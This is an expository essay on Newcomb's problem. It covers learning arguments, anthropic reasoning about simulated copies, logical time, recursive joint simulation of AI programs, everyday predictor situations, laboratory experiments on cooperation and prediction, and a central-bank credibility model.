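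Besides convergence, Kosoy asks whether a learner's payoff approaches that of the best policy, and a learner that pays the letter writer fails this test. But the test assumes the standard that the policy view defends. Someone who accepts that standard already has a reason to one-box, and showing that a learner can meet it won't persuade a two-boxer who rejects it.

Causal decision theorists could try a similar argument, since two-boxing is the only policy many learners can settle on when the predictor knows just their probabilities. This argument is no more decisive, because each side can point to a learner that settles on the choice it favors. As Bell and colleagues point out, philosophers also disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable, and a learner that settles on two-boxing here is left with an empty box.

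The argument from learning is more troubling for two-boxers when it concerns what they claim to know. A two-boxer is sure that her choice can't affect what is in the box, and this confidence also comes from experience, mostly with ordinary boxes. Suppose she lets a random draw choose for her in 10,000 rounds, and the contents match the draw 99 percent of the time. She should seriously consider that she is wrong about how this box works, and if she is, taking one box may be the right choice even under CDT. If she has seen through a transparent side that the contents never change after the draw, she can keep her view of the causes, but she has to accept that something can foresee her random draws.

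## The view that a single encounter already contains repetition

The most reliable way to predict someone's choice is to run a copy of her and watch what it chooses. If the predictor does this, the copy faces the boxes before she does, and its choice determines what goes into hers. An encounter that looks like a single round then has at least two, and the chooser can't tell which one she is in. Another version of this view doesn't require copies. In that version, the earlier rounds consist of reasoning about people who have thought about the problem for less time.

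### If you might be the copy

Suppose you know that the predictor runs one copy of you in a copy of the room, and fills the opaque box if the copy of you takes one box. The copy has your memories and thoughts, so you cannot tell whether you are the copy. Let q be your credence, or degree of belief, that you are the copy. Assume that even if you are, you care how much money the real person gets.

One-boxing puts R in the real box if you are the copy and costs you r if you are the real person. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when qR is greater than (1 − q)r. At q = 1/2, these amounts are $500,000 and $500. They are equal when q is r/(R + r), just under 0.001. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gave an early version of this argument, as did the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

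The claim that the boxes' contents are already settled is still true of the real person, but she doesn't know that she is the real person. Her situation resembles two rounds against the predictor that copies your last choice, with only the second round paying anything. If she knew which round she was in, she would one-box in the first, take both boxes in the second, and leave with $1,001,000. Because she can't tell the rounds apart, she has to follow the same plan in both, and the most she can get without randomising is $1,000,000.

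EDT also recommends taking one box here. In his 2026 paper, Neal calculates that at q = 1/2, the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy under EDT and a constant $499,500 under CDT. The EDT figure is nearly twice as large for a near-perfect predictor because it also includes the evidence your choice gives about what the other version of you chooses. At 50 percent accuracy, your choice gives no such evidence, so the two figures are equal.

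### Whether accurate prediction needs a copy

Neal recommends two-boxing against his predictor that sorts people into categories, but he doubts that such a predictor could be as accurate as 99.99 percent. Some people's choices depend on whether an old memory surfaces, or whether a pencil lead breaks while they are doing a sum. He argues that only a detailed simulation of the person's brain and surroundings could predict these choices correctly. Aaronson calls this feature of the problem "you-complete".

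The argument also needs an assumption about consciousness. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On that view, a detailed simulation of you would have experiences that it couldn't tell apart from yours. If simulations had no experiences, you could infer that you were real from the fact that you have them, and Neal would then treat the predictor like one that uses categories.

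Physics may not allow such a simulation, because nobody can copy an exact quantum state without disturbing it. Nobody knows whether human thought depends on details that fine. Neal suspects that a good simulation is possible in principle, but that simulations of some people would often choose differently from the originals. A program on a digital computer is much easier to copy exactly, though he regards its decision as a separate problem from a human's.

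His argument is more convincing for some highly accurate predictors than for others. If 99 people in 100 made up their minds about the boxes years ago and never waver, a predictor could be right about 99 percent of people by using a good questionnaire. It needs something like a simulation only if it is also right about the people who waver. Leslie's Professor Laplace is a much better candidate for a simulator because he foresaw even random, last-moment choices.

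CDT can recommend one box even if the chooser isn't sure that there is a copy. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the predictor runs one, and that if it does, she is equally likely to be either version. Then q is 0.005, and CDT compares $5,000 with $995 and recommends one box. This again depends heavily on the prize being as large as $1 million. With Mackie's prize of $10,000, the comparison is $50 with $995, and CDT recommends taking both.

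### How to divide your credence

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that tosses a coin and is right 75 percent of the time. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, so it is right half the time. After tails, it runs a copy of the chooser and fills the box only if the copy takes just that box, so it is always right.

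The chooser now has to decide how likely it is that the coin landed tails and she is the copy. This is the same question as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory in between. Halfers say her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because she would have woken either way and so learns nothing from waking. Thirders give equal credence to each of the three possible awakenings.

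For the chooser, q is 1/4 under halfing and 1/3 under thirding. CDT recommends taking one box in both cases, because the expected gain from one-boxing is $250,000 against $750 for two-boxing under halfing, and about $333,000 against $667 under thirding.

The two rules can disagree when the predictor is less accurate. Let s be the chance that it runs a copy instead of filling the box at random, so its accuracy is 1/2 + s/2. A thirder's q is s/(1 + s), and she one-boxes when sR is greater than r. This is equivalent to an accuracy above 1/2 + r/(2R), the point at which one-boxing becomes the best policy. A halfer's q is s/2, so she one-boxes when s is greater than 2r/(R + r).

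| Large prize | One-boxing is the best policy above | A thirder one-boxes above | A halfer one-boxes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50.05% | 50.05% | 50.10% |
| $10,000 | 55% | 55% | 59.1% |

With the smaller prize and a predictor that is 57 percent accurate, a policy of one-boxing averages $5,700 and a policy of two-boxing $5,300, yet a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes. The match between thirding and the best policy reflects a result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997, as Cooper and colleagues report: when a problem involves only exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the best policy.

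### Permitting the best policy and requiring it

Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors, twins and other parts of the world that respond to the chooser's policy without being exact copies of her. Her credence that she is one of them depends partly on how strongly that one responds. Given such credences, CDT permits a policy exactly when the expected payoff has a zero or negative slope as probability begins to shift from that policy towards any act. The best policy always passes this test, but other policies may pass it too.

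Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, making the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and the opposite choice otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

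CDT then permits Dorothea three policies. She may always defect, which is worth about 2.08 to her, or cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and is worth about 2.19. She may also cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy and is worth about 1.68. It passes the test because the curve of her expected payoff is flat at its minimum.

Newcomb's problem has a similar complication if the predictor runs three copies of you and predicts whatever the majority choose. Neal shows that the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than one-boxing every time. If the other versions of you are certain to one-box, your choice can't change the majority. Taking both boxes then gives you a 1/4 chance of being the real person and gaining $1,000, and you lose nothing if you are a copy.

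By the same reasoning, if all the others are certain to two-box, you should too. Always two-boxing therefore also passes the test, much as permanent two-boxing can sustain itself in a repeated game. But with one copy and the usual prizes, one-boxing is the only policy that passes.

The method can also fail completely if a predictor's behaviour jumps at some threshold, for example if it fills the box only for people at least 90 percent likely to one-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable assignment of credences makes CDT permit the best policy. They count an assignment as reasonable, roughly, if it gives some credence to your being any exact copy of yourself that might exist, and none to your being in a position that never arises.

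### Earlier rounds in thought

In 2018 Demski proposed an informal notion of *logical time*, in which one piece of reasoning comes before another if the second depends on the result of the first. A chess player can learn from a game that nobody played by imagining that she moves her bishop, seeing that she would lose, and moving something else. Newcomb's problem likewise has simpler versions, including the same problem faced by someone who has thought about it for less time. Since a reasoner can work out what happens in these versions and respond to it, Demski suggested treating all games as repeated.

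Suppose a chooser will think for an hour before she decides, and the predictor has time to follow only the first ten minutes of her reasoning. It works out what she would choose if she had to stop after one minute, after two, and so on up to ten. If she would one-box at every stage, it expects the pattern to continue and fills the opaque box. The predictor uses these hypothetical choices as it would use a record of her choices in earlier rounds.

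She knows that her actual choice is the last round. After an hour, she may reason that she no longer has an example to set, and take both boxes. The copying predictor from the ten-round game, which merely extends the pattern, will have filled the opaque box by mistake, and she leaves with $1,001,000. The foreseeing predictor, which accounts for how such reasoning usually ends, will have left it empty. The argument from the last round threatens to unravel the imaginary rounds as it did the real ones.

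It can therefore help to be early in logical time. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver gains if the other can foresee that she will go straight. A one-boxer also gains if she decides through reasoning short enough for the predictor to follow, and then sticks to her decision. Thinking for longer makes her harder to predict, which doesn't help her if the predictor responds by assuming that she will take both boxes.

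One objection is that neither the chooser nor the predictor can remember these rounds, because neither has lived through the ten-minute version. A strategy such as tit-for-tat needs past moves to respond to. A defender can reply that the players don't need to remember an earlier round if they can work out what happens in it. This seems a good reply when only the predictor has to work it out. It is weaker when two players are trying to cooperate, because they have to agree on which imaginary rounds count, and each may prefer a different history. Even if they agree, the folk theorem allows many possible outcomes, many of them bad.

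A causal decision theorist has the more basic objection that, after an hour, she can't affect what she would have chosen after ten minutes. If the predictor learned that choice by simulating her first ten minutes of thinking, then during those minutes she might be in the simulation, which would give her a causal reason to favour one box. In the eleventh minute she learns that she is real, and the reason disappears. Logical time supports one-boxing at the end of the hour only if she may treat her choice as fixing the result of similar reasoning elsewhere, which FDT allows and CDT denies.

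### Simulations inside simulations

The last round causes this trouble because the chooser can tell that she has reached it. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, describe a device that keeps players from knowing when they have reached the last round. Two AI programs are about to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and the device can simulate them both.

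A single simulation wouldn't help. If the real players watch simulated players who have no device of their own, the real players know they are real because they have watched a simulation. They defect whatever they saw, so the simulated players have no reason to cooperate either.

In the recursive version, the device simulates the players' whole situation with probability p, and otherwise refuses. The simulated players have the same device, which can run a further simulation with the same probability, and so on until a device refuses. All the players see every choice made in the simulations beneath them before making their own. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is *strategically equivalent* to an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of p, meaning that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games once the payoffs are on the same scale.

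The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its players act first and see nothing beneath them. The chance that exactly k simulations lie beneath the real players is (1 − p)pᵏ, which is also the share of total weight that a repeated game gives to the payoff k rounds after the first.

The basic proof makes three assumptions:

- The chance of running a further simulation is the same at every level.
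- The players can't tell a simulation from reality.
- Only the real players' choices affect anyone's payoff, and the simulated players care about that payoff too.

The equivalence also holds from a player's point of view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's money, suppose both players will cooperate until they see a defection beneath them and defect after that. A player who has seen only cooperation should think she is real with probability 1 − p. Thirders and many halfers agree, because she knows how many simulations lie beneath her and only one version of her sees that number. Some halfers would put the probability higher, because their rule gives more weight to possibilities in which she makes fewer choices.

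If she is real, defecting gains her $1,000. If she isn't, the players above her will see the defection and defect too, so the real version of her gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p(R − r) ≥ (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p ≥ r/R, the same threshold as for the grim trigger in the ordinary repeated game. With these payoffs r/R is 1/1,000, so cooperating is at least as good even if the device simulates only one time in a thousand.

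The weaknesses of repeated games carry over too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as are unfair arrangements, such as one where a player must put up with exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would use the device only if they all thought they would gain, which would rule out the worst of these equilibria.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations brings back unravelling. Suppose the device runs each further simulation with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three. The game is then equivalent to a four-round game whose rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. A player who sees three simulations beneath her knows that she is real, so she defects. By backward induction, players who see fewer simulations defect too.

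Unlike the argument from logical time, this one gives a causal decision theorist a reason she can accept, because a simulated player's choice causes the players above her to see it and respond. But this argument requires somebody to build the device, whereas Demski's imaginary rounds are supposed to exist already.

### Predictors that contain no copy

A predictor that relies on height and education doesn't simulate anybody. You can be sure you aren't a simulation inside it, so q is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes. CDT and EDT therefore still conflict over such predictors.

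Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction even if no simulation produced it. Their reason is that whether something counts as you should depend only on how it behaves. This is just about believable for a predictor that matches your every choice, but it is much harder to believe that you might be an entry in a table of heights. Their mathematics covers both cases, but it shows only that some credences would justify one-boxing, and a two-boxer can ask why she should have them.

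They also judge policies by an evidential standard. A causal decision theorist who could commit herself at any time after her birth would still commit to taking both boxes if the prediction relied on her genes, even though one-boxing is the best policy by that standard.

### Copies that can tell the difference

Even if the predictor does run a copy of you, the copy may be imperfect. Suppose you start with even odds of being the copy, then notice a detail of the room, such as the grain of the wood, that you would be far more likely to see if you were real. If it is more than a thousand times as likely, q falls below the threshold and CDT recommends taking both boxes. The copy doesn't see the detail and still takes one box, so the predictor fills the box and gets its forecast wrong. A long record of success with causal decision theorists would therefore be some evidence that the predictor's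 copies can't tell they are copies.

Cooper and colleagues raise a related difficulty with twins who wear different coloured shoes. Each twin can tell from her shoes that she isn't the other, but their choices may still be correlated. If she gives no credence to being her sister, CDT may rule out the best policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent some credence in being someone whose observations differ from her own. This is a demanding assumption, since each twin can see which shoes she is wearing.

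Programs with very simple surroundings avoid the problem. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob each giving a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that decides how much of their money she donates to a charity, up to $100,000. Each program receives only a list of the amounts from earlier simulations and returns a number, so it has nothing to check for signs that it is being simulated. If the programs had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

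### Copies that care only about themselves

The simulation argument assumes that the copy wants the real person to be rich. A copy that cares only about itself has nothing at stake, since it will probably stop existing soon after it chooses. As Neal points out, someone who cares only about herself should therefore choose as if she were certainly real, and CDT and EDT then disagree in the usual way.

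Neal finds the attitude bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. A copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's, and it can never be sure that it isn't her. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. This argument is less persuasive, because many people think that they will still exist tomorrow but that somebody else with their memories wouldn't be them.

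The copy needs to care only slightly about the real person's money, though. If it gives that money a fraction w of the weight it would give its own, CDT recommends one-boxing at q = 1/2 when w is above 0.001. The designer of an AI program can set its goals directly, and Kovarik and colleagues think designers would naturally want programs that care only about the real world, even when the programs are in a simulation.

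When a predictor simulates a completely self-centred causal decision theorist, her simulated copy takes both boxes because it has no reason to help her. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets only $1,000. Before the predictor examines her, she has an ordinary causal reason to become someone whose copy would care about her.

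## How far ordinary life supplies repetition, observation and prediction

Nobody has yet built a predictor that runs a copy of a person. Many people dismiss Newcomb's problem on simpler grounds, arguing that people in real life make choices repeatedly, and that others notice those choices and adjust. On this view, a causal reasoner already has good reason to leave the $1,000, and the single case is an idle puzzle. Even Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls the problem a "science-fictional situation that never has faced and never will face any real person", in a passage that Neal quotes.

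Three things have to be true before today's choice can pay off through later forecasts:

- Recurrence: you will face a similar situation again.
- Observation: whoever makes the later forecast learns what you chose today.
- Response: the later forecast changes because of what you chose.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose each is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, and you weight the next round at δ = 0.9. Today's choice has a discounted effect on the next box of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.46. With Newcomb's prizes, this is hundreds of times more than a causal decision theorist needs to one-box. But if the small prize is half the size of the large one, she needs 0.5, so the next round alone doesn't give her enough reason. Everyday temptations are seldom as small as a thousandth of what is at stake, so even if all of a person's choices belong to repeated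 sequences, later rounds may not determine what she should do in many of them.

### How each condition can fail

Repetition ends on the last day in a job, at least with that employer. Some choices can never be repeated, such as selling the family farm or donating a kidney.

Secret ballots recur every few years, but nobody sees how you voted. Similarly, if you leave a tip in a city you will never visit again, you will go on to eat in hundreds of other restaurants, but none of their waiters will know what you tipped.

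The easiest condition to overlook is that the predictor's next forecast must respond to your past behaviour. An insurer that sets premiums only by age and postcode may have a complete record of your careful driving and still charge you the same next year. Although you deal with the insurer repeatedly, your driving affects its next forecast no more than it would affect the forecast of a scanner you meet only once.

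The circumstances that remove later effects often remove the predictor too, so these failures don't by themselves produce a Newcomb problem. The waiter in the distant city served you before you tipped, but he probably served everyone in much the same way. For EDT and CDT to disagree, somebody must have forecast your choice fairly well and set your payoffs accordingly, in a dealing that has no later effects.

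A predictor problem can arise at the end of a long relationship. Suppose your manager decides before your final week whether to pay you a $2,000 leaving bonus, and will pay it only if she expects you to write careful handover notes. You will learn her decision after you have left, and you would pay $200 to avoid writing the notes. EDT favours writing them if her predictions are more than 55 percent accurate, and a manager who has worked with you for years may well do better than that.

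Even in this example, you might have other motives, such as wanting a reference or liking the colleague who will inherit your work. You also know your own record, and if the manager's forecast is based only on that record, EDT will agree with CDT. True single cases in ordinary life are probably rarer than last days and anonymous encounters, but the fact that people usually meet again doesn't show that there are none.

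### Soares on everyday mind-reading

Soares argues nearly the opposite, that most decisions people make about one another resemble Newcomb's problem, because people constantly give away information about how they decide. People form first impressions within moments and read facial expressions that the other person can't fully control. They seldom hire someone, share a flat or close a deal before getting to know the person. The resemblance to Newcomb's problem only requires that the impression correlate with what the person will do and that somebody act on it.

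He gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy gets nothing if she then acts timidly. If she acts boldly, she gets laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates tend to look shy if they know they will act timidly and confident if they know they will act boldly.

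Once the interviewer has formed an impression, timidity can save a candidate $10 and can't cost her anything. But if candidates' demeanour matches their behaviour 60 percent of the time, bold candidates average $59,996 and timid ones $40,000. Bold candidates do better on average whenever demeanour matches behaviour more than about 50.003 percent of the time.

The example is realistic, but a causal decision theorist can account for much of it. If deciding in the waiting room to be bold makes the candidate look confident, she has an ordinary causal reason to do so. People also keep reading each other throughout a conversation, so a change of mind halfway through may still improve the impression she makes. The theories' recommendations differ only between the time the interviewer stops forming an opinion and the time the candidate stops acting, which is a short period in most conversations.

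It also matters why shy-looking people act timidly. Perhaps this candidate dreads ridicule, and the dread both shows in her face and makes her timid. Acting boldly would then be evidence that she had looked less shy, but deciding to be bold wouldn't have changed her face. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure, and there even FDT recommends the same act as CDT. Soares needs cases in which the signal would have been different if the decision had been different, and a correlation between demeanour and behaviour isn't enough to identify them.

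Soares accepts that people mostly do well in these situations because they value honesty and fairness for their own sake or worry about their reputations. He grants that these attitudes may have developed because people in small tribes met repeatedly, but argues that the situations are Newcomb-like wherever the attitudes came from. That is fair, but CDT also recommends honesty to anyone who cares enough about it, so we can't infer from such behaviour which decision theory a person follows.

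Others doubt that everyday cases are of much use in studying Newcomb's problem. *Operationalizing Newcomb's Problem* allows that such problems may be the norm but finds most real situations too unclear to show why CDT is inadequate. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, complains that real-life analogues have diverted attention from the puzzle's defining feature, the peculiar apparent link between a choice and box contents that are already fixed. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal also quotes, argues that no real-life example proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem. He challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

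### How well people read each other

In 1993 Frank, Gilovich and Regan measured how accurate these everyday forecasts are. They put 99 people in groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that its members would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Each person also predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, so this was a harder test than judging strangers with nothing to hide.

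Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Defecting gained a player $1 whatever the partner did, and a partner's cooperation was worth $2, so r/R was 0.5. If the partner cooperates exactly when she expects cooperation, EDT recommends cooperating only when her predictions are more than 75 percent accurate.

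Frank and his colleagues found that people predicted better than chance whether a partner would cooperate. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined those results with two earlier replications and three new studies. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of predicting cooperation from a partner who cooperates divided by the odds of predicting it from one who defects. A ratio of 1 means that predictions are no better than chance. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

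A predictor who recognised 75 percent of cooperators and 75 percent of defectors would have an odds ratio of 9. A ratio of 2.19 corresponds to recognising just under 60 percent of each, which is the highest average of the two rates that this ratio allows. Even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 65 percent. Half an hour of conversation doesn't seem to give predictors nearly the accuracy EDT needs at these stakes.

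The results varied a lot, and one of the new studies, which included groups of four, found no accuracy. Like earlier researchers, Sparks and colleagues also left out players who had openly promised to defect. Partners correctly believed those promises, so including these players would have raised the accuracy estimate. However, a player who correctly expects you to cooperate may still defect, which weakens the link between your choice and hers.

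The theories still conflict at 60 percent accuracy when r is less than about a fifth of R. Many everyday favours probably meet that condition. Lending a neighbour a ladder takes almost no effort, and having a neighbour who would do the same can save you a lot of time and money. Whether people's everyday predictions of each other create predictor problems therefore depends at least as much on the stakes as on how accurate the predictions are.

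People might get better both at reading each other and at hiding their intentions. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race between the two abilities, which could end in a standoff or leave either one ahead. That is some reason not to expect strangers to become much more transparent.

The players also may not have treated the game as a single encounter. Sparks and colleagues point out that even pictures of eyes can make people more cooperative when nobody is watching. Several minutes of conversation with another student at the same university could easily have a similar effect. Whatever the experimenters had promised, participants probably sensed some chance that their choice would affect them later. If so, some of the cooperation in these studies came from that expectation, though it is hard to say how much.

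### Cooperation and the chance of another round

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, varied the chance of another round. He had 390 students play Prisoner's Dilemmas for money through computer terminals. No pair met in more than one game, and he arranged the pairings so that nobody's choices could affect how a future partner behaved. In some sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In others, everyone knew the number of rounds from the start.

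Once players had some experience, they cooperated about 9 percent of the time in single games, 27 percent when there was a one in two chance of another round, and 37 percent when the chance was three in four.

These figures alone don't show that people were thinking about the future in the way game theory describes. Perhaps they just cooperate more in longer games. Dal Bó therefore compared games with a random end to games with a known end that had the same expected length:

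| Expected length | Round | Cooperation, random end | Cooperation, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | First | 31% | 13% |
| 2 rounds | Second | 26% | 7% |
| 4 rounds | First | 46% | 35% |
| 4 rounds | Fourth | 35% | 11% |

In the fourth round of a four-round game, cooperation fell almost to the level of a single-round game. Players cooperated more than three times as often in the fourth round when a die roll would decide whether the game continued. Many players evidently anticipated the end, since they also cooperated less in the first round if they knew when the game would stop.

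Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. By the grim-trigger calculation, mutual cooperation needs the chance of another round, δ, to be at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second. When δ was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. So a modest change in the payoffs, which moved the threshold across 0.5, made a large difference to cooperation.

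Most pairs still failed to cooperate when they could have. With a three in four chance of another round, both players defected in nearly half of all rounds, although mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under either set of payoffs. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette gave each player between 23 and 77 repeated games and found that cooperation could be hard to establish even among experienced players. Where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, it declined as players gained experience. *Facing the Grim Truth* also notes that many people in such experiments always defect, even when another round is likely enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. In practice, then, repetition solves predictor problems only some of the time.

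The experiments also show that cooperation depends heavily on observation. Dal Bó reports a study by Duffy and Ochs in which the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. Players cooperated 55 percent of the time when they kept the same partner and 6 percent of the time when they got a new random partner after every round. The second group made the same kind of choice repeatedly, but each new partner had no way of knowing what they had done before.

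Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, found that anonymous strangers who interact indefinitely can sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing people promote it significantly. One possible reason is that a person you cheat may go on to cheat others, who then cheat you, even if none of them knows who started it.

Dal Bó thinks that people's interactions very rarely have a clear final stage that everyone knows about. People learn early in life that today's behaviour can affect how others treat them later, and a few may carry these habits into laboratory games that really do end. This is the best evidence-based version of the claim that life is sequential, but it concerns how often one-off interactions occur, and Dal Bó's data show that people can learn to treat those interactions differently. In his one-off games, cooperation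 fell from 26 percent in the first match to 5 percent in the tenth.

### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

None of those players faced a predictor. A few researchers besides Shafir and Tversky have built versions of Newcomb's problem itself. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) tracked participants' mouse movements while they read the instructions and while they chose. From these movements, the researchers could predict 73 percent of the choices before participants made them.

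If a predictor recognised one-boxers and two-boxers equally well at that rate, EDT and CDT would conflict whenever the small prize was less than 46 percent of the large one. But an overall success rate doesn't show that it recognised both equally well. And a predictor that relied on movements made during the decision couldn't have filled the box much earlier.

Naito and Shirado (2026) ran the largest recent experiments, four studies with 1,305 people, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. In the two main studies, participants could take a box that held either $3 or nothing, or take that box and a sure $1. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that nothing they did could now change the contents. They said nothing about the system's accuracy, and it wasn't actually predicting anything. Everyone chose once. For comparison,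 other participants faced the same boxes with a random device in place of the AI.

| | AI system | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study, one-boxing | 41% | 26% |
| Second study, one-boxing | 42–45% | 15% |

Later rounds can't easily explain this gap, because both groups had the same prospects after the experiment. Some people may have imagined that an AI system would remember them, but most of the difference probably comes from the idea of prediction itself. That counts against Schmidt-Petri's proposal that one-boxers are thinking of a repeated game, at least as a full explanation. Some one-boxing may also be just confusion, since 15 to 26 percent gave up a dollar when only chance was involved.

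The participants weren't straightforwardly following EDT either. With these prizes r/R is a third, so one-boxing has the higher evidential value only if the predictor is more than two-thirds accurate. In the second study, participants on average expected the AI to match their own choice about 62 or 63 times in 100, and one-boxers weren't noticeably more confident in the AI than two-boxers. The comparison is rough, because some participants may have had much stronger beliefs than the average and the question covered only the choice each person had made. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxing also depends on people's tendency to act as they already expect to act.

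A third study put the problem into everyday stories. In one, a phone company has predicted whether you are a light user of data and has already decided whether you will get a cheaper plan this year. You then choose whether to claim a free data coupon. Across three such stories, 27 percent of participants made the choice corresponding to one-boxing when an AI system had made the prediction, 37 percent when human experts had, and 11 percent when nobody had.

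These stories isolate a single choice less well than Newcomb's boxes do. The phone company has fixed this year's plan, but it looks at past usage and will presumably decide again next year, so a causal reasoner could decline the coupon to look like a light user when it does. Realistic predictor stories with no later effects are difficult to write, which supports the view that most choices in life belong to a sequence.

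Only the fourth study repeated the choice. Its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the outcome after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. The study therefore included repetition and observation, but the predictions never depended on what participants did. Naito and Shirado didn't tell participants that the predictions were fixed.

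When the AI always predicted one-boxing, the share of participants who took one box stayed about the same. These participants found $3 every time and had no reason to suspect that taking the other box too would have earned them another dollar. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, one-boxers kept finding nothing, and their share fell. In the fifth round, 31 percent still took one box, about twice the share who had done so against the random device in the second study.

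In the early rounds, a participant who suspected that the AI was learning from her choices had an ordinary causal reason to take one box. If the AI forecast that she would repeat her last choice, one-boxing would have been worth giving up the dollar at any δ above a third. Her choice in the fifth round is better evidence of reasoning about the forecast itself, provided she realised that it was the last round. No one seems to have run the most helpful experiment, in which participants could check the predictor's accuracy themselves and only some of their choices affected later forecasts.

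### A central bank and its public

Monetary policy is close to the best case for the claim that repetition is what matters in predictor problems. A central bank makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, everyone can see the inflation that follows, and the public revises its forecasts. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) describes how Frydman and colleagues (1982) and Broome (1989) compared monetary policy to Newcomb's problem. The public forecasts what the bank will do, and the bank then decides whether to expand the money supply.

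| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank doesn't expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Bank expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

Expanding is better for the bank whatever the public expects, just as two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box holds. The public knows this and expects expansion, so the bank ends up with inflation and no extra employment. It would have done better if it could have committed beforehand to not expanding.

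The bank's situation resembles Newcomb's problem more in its payoffs than in how the public makes its forecast. The public may be right just because it knows the bank's incentives, like the predictor that expects everybody to take both boxes. EDT and CDT disagree only if the public can tell one kind of banker from another.

In 1983 the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon asked how far repetition could replace a binding commitment. Their model lets the bank choose any rate of inflation. Measure inflation as a fraction of the rate the bank would choose without commitment, so that this rate is 1. Let x be actual inflation and e the inflation the public expected. With suitable units, the bank's cost in one period is

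x² − 2(x − e).

The x² term represents the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The other term represents the benefit of inflation above what people expected, which raises employment. Whatever e is, the cost is lowest at x = 1, so the public expects 1 and the bank's cost is 1. If the bank could commit to zero inflation, its cost would be 0.

If the bank can choose only between those two rates, the four possible costs are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The bank gains 1 by inflating, whatever the public expects, and it gains 2 if the public expects no inflation, whether or not it inflates. So r/R is 0.5, as in the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan.

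Suppose the bank promises to keep inflation at a lower level k in every period. If it breaks the promise, the public expects inflation of 1 in the next period and then trusts the bank again.

- Keeping the promise costs k² each period.
- Breaking it means choosing x = 1 when e = k, which costs 2k − 1. The bank saves k² − (2k − 1) = (1 − k)².
- In the next period, the public expects 1 and the bank's best choice is 1. This costs 1 instead of k², so the bank loses an extra 1 − k², which counts for δ(1 − k²) today.

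The promise is believable if the saving is no larger than the later loss:

(1 − k)² ≤ δ(1 − k²).

Since 1 − k² is (1 − k)(1 + k), dividing both sides by 1 − k gives 1 − k ≤ δ(1 + k), and so

k ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9, repetition achieves most, but not all, of what a commitment would. The lowest sustainable inflation is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 percent of the level without commitment. If that level were 10 percent a year, the bank could credibly promise about half a percent. It couldn't credibly promise zero at any δ below 1, because the saving from one surprise would be 1 and the later loss only δ.

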